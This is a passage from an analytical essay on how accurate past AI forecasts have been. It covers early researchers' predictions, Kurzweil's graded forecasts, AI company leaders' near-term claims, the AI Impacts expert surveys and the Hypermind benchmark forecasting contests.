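But Simon and Newell may not have been typical of their colleagues. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that most of them expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more. That meant 2022 or later, so events have not shown their answer to be too early. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* likewise finds that public statements from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, whereas the answers to a larger early survey were not. Its data include only six of those early statements,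 but all six gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. The excessive optimism of early long-range forecasts may therefore have been particular to people who made public predictions.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's forecasts in the 1960s fit only half of Amara's law, because he was right about the short run but too pessimistic about the long run. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he correctly predicted that the excitement about AI would fade and that good chess programs were a long way off. He saw a recurring pattern in which AI researchers had an early success, made lofty claims, ran into unexpected difficulties and ended up disappointed. But he also wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines.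 Armstrong and colleagues admire his diagnosis of the field but think he pushed it too far.

### Dates for human-level AI

A few famous predictions can illustrate almost any theory, so researchers have also tried to collect as many as they could. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a set of 257 AI predictions made from 1950 onwards. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature to assemble the set for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

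Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and, for a probability forecast, the year with a 50% chance. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something slightly below human level, he used that date unadjusted. These rules required some judgement. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule could put their predictions 50 years apart.

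The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after leaving out dates beyond 2100. Yet more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Armstrong and Sotala discuss a cynical explanation: a date about twenty years away makes someone's work seem relevant now but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. They also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

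Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predict the same dates as everyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil and Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted using corrected groups. The share who predicted AI in 10 to 25 years was 54% among researchers working on general AI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but the clustering of predictions in that range seems to come mainly from people whose work is about general AI or the future.

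None of this yet shows whether the predictions as a whole are too early. By 2012, 15 of them had passed their dates without human-level AI, so those were certainly overshoots. But no prediction can be shown to be too late until human-level AI exists, so a scorer who looks only at expired dates will find nothing but overshoots. This is the reverse of the censoring problem described earlier.

The median date in the collection was 2030, and it stayed the same after AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, about half of the predictions will have been too early and half too late, but if it arrives in 2050, most will have been too early.

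The older predictions allow a firmer conclusion. People have predicted much the same wait whenever they were asked, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the length of the predicted wait. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1970 was too early by at least 36 years, while someone who said it in 2010 could still be exactly right. Since both predicted the same wait, the difference in error must come from the year in which they made the prediction.

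### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

A better test compares forecasts that one person made at the same time for two different dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted what the world would be like in 2009 and in 2019.

Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and graded as many as they had time for, on a five-point scale from true to false with "cannot decide" in the middle. Together they made 531 assessments. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil had obviously chosen 2009 as a round ten years from 1999.

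Armstrong's first report on the results, *Assessing Kurzweil*, includes grades from a second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers made about 3,000 assessments of 105 statements.

| Verdict | 2009 predictions, nine volunteers | 2009 predictions, Youtopia | 2019 predictions, 34 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
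| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 41% | 50% |

Most of the volunteer graders' verdicts were that Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 had not come true. If the predictions had followed Amara's law, they would have been too cautious. The graders agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they judged false. These were about virtual presence, and included phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

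The fall in the share of Kurzweil's predictions judged true, from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019, probably exaggerates the effect of the longer horizon. Two groups who graded the same 2009 predictions were 12 points apart, and the 2019 figure is only six points below the harsher group's 30%. Armstrong and colleagues trust the Youtopia test less because it was neither blinded nor randomised. The 2009 predictions were also given two extra years to come true, while the 2019 volunteers were told to judge the world as it was in 2019. This excluded at least two predictions, about remote teaching and remote meetings, that the pandemic made true in 2020. The two sets of predictions also covered different things, and Kurzweil's claims about 2019 were much bolder than those about 2009.

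The grading was also unlikely to detect predictions that were too cautious. If Kurzweil described something as common in 2009 and it had been common since 2004, the volunteers would have marked the statement true. Only a statement that something would still be missing or rare could be marked false for being too cautious, and Kurzweil made few of those. The results are therefore good evidence that many of his predictions were too early, but not that few were too late.

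Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil predicted the right developments but got the timing wrong. If everything arrives about a decade late, his predictions for 2019 should be mostly true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he predicted, they should be mostly true by 2039. A constant ten-year delay gives a log ratio of −1 for the ten-year predictions and about −0.6 for the twenty-year ones, while a doubling of every wait gives −1 for both, so the errors are overshoots in either case. One of the readers who raised these ideas gave the first a 15% chance of being right and the second 25%.

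The predictions about software seem to have done better. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed around 2020 that the clearest failures were in hardware and biology. Kurzweil had expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, but silicon still dominated. Neural networks, however, were in wide use, and speech recognition and translation apps had recently become good enough for everyday conversation. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating from existing language software. Kurzweil's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well he forecast AI.

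The volunteers often disagreed. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, also by Armstrong, lists the average grade and the spread for every 2019 statement. The average standard deviation on the five-point scale was 0.97, where 0 means full agreement and 2 means an even split between "true" and "false". The volunteers disagreed most over whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer was rarely a problem, which depends on what "rarely" means. Some statements were much easier to get right than others. One of the 2009 volunteers graded "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel as false, but gave Kurzweil credit for adding that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

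Kurzweil judged 102 of 108 of the 2009 predictions correct (94%) in one count and 127 of 147 (86%) in another, while the more generous group of volunteers put the figure at 42%. Another commenter listed possible reasons for the gap: Kurzweil wrote vaguely, he may have divided the text into predictions differently, the volunteers may not have known about the newest products, and he may have thought those products were more widespread than they were. Armstrong and colleagues still think 42% is impressive for predictions this specific. They conclude that readers should trust Kurzweil's model, in which computing power keeps growing exponentially, more than his judgement, since someone who gives themselves 94% has little reason to correct their mistakes.

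### What company leaders said would happen by 2025

Since 2024, the heads of AI companies have made many predictions with deadlines a few months to two years away. Amara's law and the planning fallacy both imply that such predictions will overestimate progress by the deadline.

The most closely watched prediction came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 10 March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The six-month deadline was 10 September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, disagreed the next day and expected AI to write 20–30% of code.

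Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. The prediction was clearly wrong in September for the software industry as a whole. In October, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, took the more charitable reading that he meant Anthropic's code in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and the company-wide figure might have been close to that if it included throwaway scripts. Amodei had just told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this by saying it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

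Redwood Research expected that Anthropic would reach 90% AI-written code between 9 and 15 months after the prediction. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. A blogger at Daring Fireball had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it. A year after the prediction, the blog's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right, but that his main mistake was oversimplifying. If the forecast is taken as 4.5 months, the middle of Amodei's range, and the true wait was 9 to 15 months, the event took 2 to 3.3 times as long as predicted. Krishna's forecast was too low, at least for companies such as Anthropic, where AI was already writing more than 30% of the code by October.

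The share of lines written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI is doing. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of lines, engineers would get less than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Amodei agreed in the interview with Patel that it was a "very weak criterion" and listed several harder ones: AI writing every line, then doing 90% of a software engineer's whole job, then all of it, and only after that a 90% fall in demand for engineers. Someone who took the original prediction to be about jobs would have judged it a much larger overshoot than someone who counted lines.

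In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, counts this prediction as missed. That may be too harsh on the first part, since programmers used coding agents widely in 2025 and Amodei told Patel that large banks and drug companies were adopting Anthropic's. The second part is more doubtful, because Patel had not seen the surge in new software that one would expect if these tools had greatly increased output. Altman wrote "may" and gave no figure for "materially", so later events cannot establish how far off the prediction was.

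Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such predictions, rates this "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's abilities are too uneven for an easy comparison. In 2025 Musk moved the date, saying that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and otherwise "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026.

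The deadline for Anthropic's most formal forecast is also close. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to another Redwood Research post. It defined this partly as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Yet in the same month Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, with 70 or 80% confidence, that such models were two, three or perhaps four years away. The deadline for scoring the forecast is therefore early 2027 if the written version is used, but could be as late as 2029 if the spoken one is.

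AI companies have sometimes been too cautious, even in one-year forecasts. In a 2025 statement quoted by Taylor, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics and a Millennium Prize problem. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came much closer in mid-2025, when he thought it likely that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

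### Mostly wrong, or only slightly early?

Two reviewers of recent public predictions reached very different conclusions. Taylor graded predictions about 2025 on the forum LessWrong and found that nine of the 12 that received a verdict had overestimated progress. One was right (Marcus's prediction that no system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks) and one was partly right. The only one that underestimated progress was Taylor's own, which was also the oldest, from 2023. Todd, writing in October 2026, thought that nearly everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. The main exception was company leaders, whom Todd considered only a little too optimistic. Todd thought a reader would have done "pretty well" by expecting whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

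Part of the explanation is that they had different people's predictions in mind. Taylor graded a convenience sample of 12 predictions, including some from anonymous social media accounts and people offering bets, and warned of a selection effect, since people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect a lot. Only a few of the 12 came from people who run AI companies.

They also measured error differently. Taylor checked whether each prediction had come true by its deadline, so one that came true three months late counted as false, as did one that may never come true. Todd considered how late the predicted events were, and had ten more months of progress to look at. One forecaster in Taylor's review had given a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's "o" series would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None had by the end of that year, but an AI solved one less than nine months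 later.

Both are compatible with a real overshoot in short-range forecasts. Todd's "only a little" describes the error in months. As a ratio, a wait of 18 months instead of six is a threefold delay, or a log ratio of −1.6, which is not much better than Simon and Newell's −2 for chess. Amodei's prediction about code fits within Todd's range, since the likely wait of 9 to 15 months is less than three times the six months Amodei allowed. The rule is not yet much use for judging Musk's claim or the second half of Altman's. If it applies to longer forecasts at all, both could come true years late and still count as successes.

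It is also unclear whether these delays grow with the horizon. Suppose a company leader said in 2025 that AI would surpass nearly all people at nearly everything within three years. If leaders' forecasts can take up to three times as long as stated, this could happen as late as 2034, but if they are at most a year late, it would happen by 2029. The only medium-range evidence is what leaders remember predicting. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and some colleagues expected models to be earning billions of dollars and helping with programming within five years, both of which happened. He also told Patel that the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take a year or two. But people tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, which is why Armstrong and colleagues advise using only what someone wrote at the time.

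## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Surveys avoid the main defect of public predictions, which is that forecasters choose their own questions and dates. The longest-running survey about AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Many of the 2016 questions had a ten-year horizon, which ended in mid-2026.

### How the survey works

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues conducted the first round in May and June 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would be no more likely than others to take part. The respondents were broadly similar to a sample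 of non-respondents in citations, seniority and country of origin.

The most useful questions for scoring cover 32 milestones, from beating the best Angry Birds players to proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. Each respondent saw four chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people forecast each milestone.

The researchers predicted when each task would become feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that "feasible" meant one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task in under a year if it chose to. The forecasts are therefore about capability, not deployment. A task can be feasible even if no laboratory has tried it, and if a laboratory first does a task in early 2027, it was already feasible in mid-2026. However, people scoring the forecasts can usually see only what laboratories have done.

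Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which produced later dates. One question asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate among respondents who gave years was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, compared with 30% among those who gave probabilities.

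Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the combined forecast. One milestone was writing an essay that would get high grades in a high-school history class. The median answer from people who gave years was seven years, while those who gave probabilities thought it 25% likely within ten years and 50% likely within twenty. The combined forecast was 9.6 years. Adamczewski points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The raw answers are also coarse. Among people who gave years, the median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones.

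### The score in early 2023

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Levermore scored the forecasts of respondents who had answered with years. Because the definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to do the work, Levermore compared their forecasts for five and a half years ahead with what AI had publicly achieved by the scoring date. As mentioned earlier, the forecasts implied that about nine milestones would be met, and ten were. Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number met was 7 to 15.

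The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore also calculated what they would have scored if they had expected everything sooner or later.

| Change to every forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both) |

This comparison shows whether the researchers generally expected milestones too soon or too late, which a Brier score alone does not. If they had expected them too soon, moving every date later should have improved the score, and if too late, moving every date earlier should have. Both changes made the score worse, so the 2016 forecasts show little overall bias at a medium horizon.

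The score is not very impressive. Ten of 32 is about 31%, and someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though they would have needed to know the total in advance. Levermore reassigned the forecasts to milestones at random and got 0.31, which is worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. The researchers probably had only a rough idea of which milestones would come first.

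Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers gave seven milestones at least a 50% chance, but less than 90%, of being reached in time. Four of those weren't reached, all in games or robotics: StarCraft II, Angry Birds, beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry. Six of the ten milestones that were reached, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs, had been given chances well below 50%. The overall bias is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

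Levermore's verdicts are also open to dispute, and Levermore acknowledged that they were somewhat subjective. The history essay counted as unmet in February 2023, but answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access counted as met. Someone else could reasonably have decided the reverse on both.

Levermore could not score the other half of the respondents, because the earliest date they were asked about was ten years away. These respondents generally expected slower progress. If their probabilities could be included, the expected number would probably fall below nine, and the researchers as a whole would look slightly too cautious.

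### The ten-year deadline

Grace and colleagues reported that the researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, meaning that they gave each of the 20 at least an even chance of arriving by then. If each had exactly a 50% chance, about ten should arrive in that time, not all 20.

Adding up the probabilities gives a fairer target. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median ten-year chances for all 32 milestones add up to 12.9. For respondents who gave years, estimating the ten-year chances by drawing straight lines between their median answers gives a sum of about 18.5. The two sums average about 16. These sums are approximate because they add medians rather than each person's full forecast.

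The number of milestones expected within ten years depends even more on the form of the question. For 28 of the 32 milestones, the median was ten years or less among people who gave years, but only 16 had a median chance of at least 50% within ten years among people who gave probabilities.

The table sorts the 20 milestones by their probable status in late 2026. The first row follows Levermore, and the other rows are based on comparing the survey's wording with what AI can do now.

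| Standing | Milestones | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Met by February 2023, according to Levermore | Grouping images of unfamiliar objects; transcribing speech; sorting very long lists; writing simple Python code; three kinds of factual question; winning the World Series of Poker | 8 |
| Met since then, on an ordinary reading | Translating as well as an untrained bilingual person; writing the history essay | 2 |
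| Disputed or hard to check | Phone banking; reading aloud; recognising an object seen only once; translating speech learned from subtitled films; StarCraft II; Angry Birds; both Atari milestones | 8 |
| Probably unmet | Folding laundry; assembling any Lego set | 2 |

Language models now routinely write essays and translate. The essay task also requires passing plagiarism detectors, which is much harder if these include software that looks for AI-written text as well as copied passages.

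Most of the disputed milestones include conditions that few people would have a reason to test. The phone-banking system must not annoy customers more than human operators do, and an expert listener must be unable to tell the reading voice from a voice actor's. The StarCraft II player has to work from a video of the screen, and the translation system has to learn the new language from subtitled films alone. If no laboratory tries to meet these conditions, a scorer has to guess whether one could have succeeded within a year. The robotics milestones are easier to judge because their standards are so demanding. The laundry robot has to match the speed and quality of a typical clothing-shop employee, and the Lego robot has to build any set with unspecialised hardware.

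On this count, between 10 and 18 of the 20 milestones have arrived. One group of respondents expected about 10, and the other about 14. The respondents may therefore have underestimated progress or shown almost no bias, but they did not greatly overestimate it. Their ten-year forecasts look very different from Simon and Newell's failed long-range forecasts.

The researchers thought the other 12 milestones would probably take more than ten years, but Levermore had already counted two of them as met in 2023: making a video of a scene from a new angle and explaining a computer's moves in a game. The researchers had expected both to take only slightly more than ten years, so neither was much of a surprise. Their forecasts about mathematics were much further off.

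### Open problems in mathematics

Researchers surveyed in 2016 thought AI would have an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, in about 34 years, or around 2050. They forecast that AI would routinely think of and prove publishable theorems in about 43 years, or around 2059.

The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports shorter but still distant forecasts from October 2023. The researchers surveyed expected AI to take 22 years to produce publishable theorems and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the median for solving such a problem was about 2054 in December 2024. The date had therefore moved slightly later, unless the answers were combined differently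 for the two figures.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Researchers had expected this to take nearly thirty years, but it took 21 months, about one-seventeenth as long. The log ratio is about +4, compared with −2 for Simon and Newell's chess prediction.

Todd, who is more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, was also surprised, having given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Todd had suspected that solving difficult problems with known answers might be much easier than having new insights.

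A system that can solve famous open problems can almost certainly match the best students in the Putnam competition, which was one of the 2016 milestones. The theorem milestone is less clear, because it requires AI to come up with the theorems as well, and people had posed these problems. September 2026 was about three months after the ten years ended, but the definition of "feasible" allows for that.

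Because of censoring, it is fairer to count the arrivals among all the 2016 milestones with a combined forecast of more than twenty years than to judge the researchers by their worst result alone. There were three such milestones: the Putnam competition, publishable theorems, and a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. The respondents who gave probabilities gave these a 5%, 5% and 1% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, or about 0.1 expected arrivals in total. The other respondents' answers imply no more than 0.3. At least one of the three has arrived, and probably two.

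Censoring can't explain that undershoot. But the two mathematics milestones depend on the same advances, so they are closer to one surprise than two. Across 32 milestones, it would not be strange if one or two independent events with a 5% chance happened. The 2016 survey shows that researchers badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics over ten years, but not that they underestimate AI progress in general over that period.

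The forecasts from 2023 and 2024 are harder to attribute to bad luck, because the researchers had seen large language models by then and still expected a solution to take decades. These forecasts are also less useful for testing Amara's law. In response to the survey's standard questions, researchers gave either years for fixed probabilities or probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, so their answers don't show how likely they thought a solution was within two years. Someone with a median of thirty years might have given that a 1% or an 8% chance, and the outcome would count much more heavily against the 1% forecast.

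### Forecasts made too late to be forecasts

Some of the researchers' forecasts for easier tasks also lagged behind actual progress. The 2022 survey, which ran from June to August, repeated all 32 milestones with small changes to the wording, including any that AI Impacts thought AI had already achieved. The combined forecast for every task was a future date. Roughly six months after the survey closed, Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks.

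In October 2023, researchers again gave future dates for writing simple Python code, answering factual questions and winning at poker, all of which Levermore had counted as met eight months earlier. Either Levermore was too generous or many researchers were not keeping up with results outside their own area. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, because asking how many years it will be until a task becomes feasible suggests that it isn't feasible yet.

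The 2023 survey added more demanding practical tasks. The researchers surveyed thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and that it could download and fine-tune a language model without help. If AI can do these tasks before 2028, the forecasts will look too late, but they can't look too early until then. The 2016 forecast of an AI truck driver by 2027 will be one of the survey's first forecasts about a whole occupation to be tested.

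### The moving date for human-level AI

The survey's most widely quoted result is the forecast date for HLMI. The survey also includes a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The table shows the years by which respondents gave each an even chance, as reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published version of the 2024 preprint.

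| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions describe nearly the same event. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it about 70 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents had to think about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

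The gap makes long-run bias hard to measure. If machines could do every task and every occupation by 2080, the 2023 researchers' forecasts would have been 33 years too early on one question and 36 years too late on the other. Forecasts also depended on whether researchers gave years or probabilities. In 2023, those who gave years put HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, so an arrival in 2048 would make half of the survey too optimistic and the other half too pessimistic. Forecasts also varied widely with where researchers had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America.

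The forecast date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), at least, was stable before 2023. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences the year before, and 524 of the 2,652 they contacted took part. The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2060, almost exactly the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although the definition was slightly different. Their median probability of an extremely good outcome for humanity was 20%, the same as in 2016. The 13-year change between 2022 and 2023 therefore seems unlikely to be just normal variation between samples.

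A change in who answered doesn't seem to explain it either. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys and probably changed many researchers' minds. AI Impacts' summary of the December 2024 round is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

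### What the revisions can prove

The drop of 13 years in little more than one year is weaker evidence than it seems that the earlier forecast was much too late. The test for bias in revisions, described earlier, applies to probabilities, and these changed less dramatically than the date. The researchers surveyed in 2022 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. In the 2023 survey, the probability for 2047 was 50%. An unbiased forecaster who starts at 33% can reach 50% up to two-thirds of the time.

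The revision was also a response to one burst of news. Several revisions in the same direction would be stronger evidence, but the date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier. No revision can show that the new date is right, since researchers can overreact to news as well as catch up with it.

The answers are more informative about one popular explanation for late forecasts, that people extend exponential growth in a straight line. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Projecting the same rate of progress forward gave a median of 19 years, while the researchers' combined forecast for HLMI was 24 years, or 2047. The difference may be because human-level performance in one area is easier than HLMI, which requires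 every task. But the researchers did not arrive at 2047 simply by extending past progress at a constant speed, and 60% of them thought that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

Between 2016 and 2023, the survey's forecasts also changed in a way that resembles Amara's law. Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 tasks and found that researchers had moved 15 of them later, while their forecast for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. These changes may seem to show that the researchers had expected too much in the near future and too little in the distant one.

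Much of that pattern could come from the way the survey works. For at least seven of the original 32 milestones, the date forecast in 2016 had already passed by October 2023. Any new forecast had to be later, even for poker, which Levermore had already counted as met. Comparing the 2016 forecasts with what happened is more reliable and gives a different result. They predicted roughly the right number of milestones by 2023, did not greatly overestimate progress by 2026, and severely underestimated progress in mathematics.

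## Forecasting tournaments that scored AI benchmarks

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers choose the questions and deadlines and reward accuracy. Two tournaments, one in 2021 and one in 2022, asked what scores AI would reach on particular benchmarks by particular dates. These forecasts are easier to score than the survey milestones because nobody has to judge whether a task is "feasible". The 2021 tournament asked the same people about four dates at once. This comes close to the fair test of Amara's law described earlier, although the longest horizon was less than four years.

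### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that runs paid forecasting contests. Participants gave a probability distribution for the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years, with more money for the later deadlines.

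Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two tested vision models. Something Something v2 measures how well models recognise what is happening in videos, and a version of the image set CIFAR-10 measures how well they classify images altered to fool them.

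MATH looked especially hard because the best model solved about 7% of the problems, while computer science undergraduates solved between 40% and 90%. In *Language models surprised us* (2023), Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper quote the benchmark's creators as saying that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results. The forecasters had expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, but the best score was 67.5%. Both scores were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The vision forecasts were much closer. They were 2.3 points too low for video and 3.8 points too high for altered images, and both results fell inside the intervals.

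A single paper determined both the sign and the size of the one-year error on MATH. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model whose results appeared at most a day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had closed two days earlier. The later deadlines are better evidence because their outcomes did not depend on a single week's results.

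### The error at four deadlines

The table compares the 2021 forecasts for MATH with the best scores at each deadline. The last column uses log odds, the scale introduced earlier for scores near a floor or ceiling.

| Deadline (30 June) | Median forecast | Best score | Signed error in points | Signed error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | −38 | −1.9 |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | −49 | −2.2 |
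| 2024, without tools | 31% | at least 69.6% | at least 39 too low | at least 1.6 too low |
| 2024, if models may run code | 31% | at least 84.3% | at least 53 too low | at least 2.5 too low |
| 2025 | 52% | 97.3% on a 500-problem subset | −45 | −3.5 |

The table has two rows for 2024 because people disagreed about the rules. GPT-4 scored 84.3% in August 2023 when it could write and run programs, but human contestants took the original tests without calculators. By 2025 models had saturated MATH, and developers usually tested them on a subset of 500 problems.

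The forecasters predicted scores that were too low at every deadline. The error looks fairly steady in percentage points, but in log odds it was nearly twice as large in 2025 as in 2022. The 2025 log-odds error is sensitive to small differences in scores near 100%, but it would still have been −2.9 if the final score had been only 95%.

Minerva's sudden jump does not account for all of this, because progress after Minerva was also faster than forecast. The forecasters expected the log odds to rise by 2.0 between June 2022 and June 2025, but the actual rise was 3.6. They also expected a score of about 50% after 45 months, but it came after 10. That is a log ratio of slightly more than +2, about as large as the error in Simon and Newell's chess prediction but in the opposite direction.

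The forecasters underestimated MMLU scores twice at a horizon of about a year. In July 2022, the median Hypermind forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, but GPT-4 reached 86.4%. The error grew from 10 points in the first year to 14 in the second, or from −0.4 to −0.9 in log odds. By 2025, leading models were scoring above 90%.

These results fit a pattern of forecasts that are too low at every horizon better than they fit Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Correcting for Amara's law would have lowered a one-year MATH forecast that was already far too low.

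### Poor forecasters or surprising progress?

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. With 60 to 70 people sharing each prize, the average payout was about $20 per question. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which made some forecasters look more confident than they were. Most professional forecasters had more experience with geopolitics than with AI.

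Better-paid forecasters also did badly. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Its members could enter any distribution. They gave about a 75% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be no higher than 50.3%, a score that Minerva reached about four years early.

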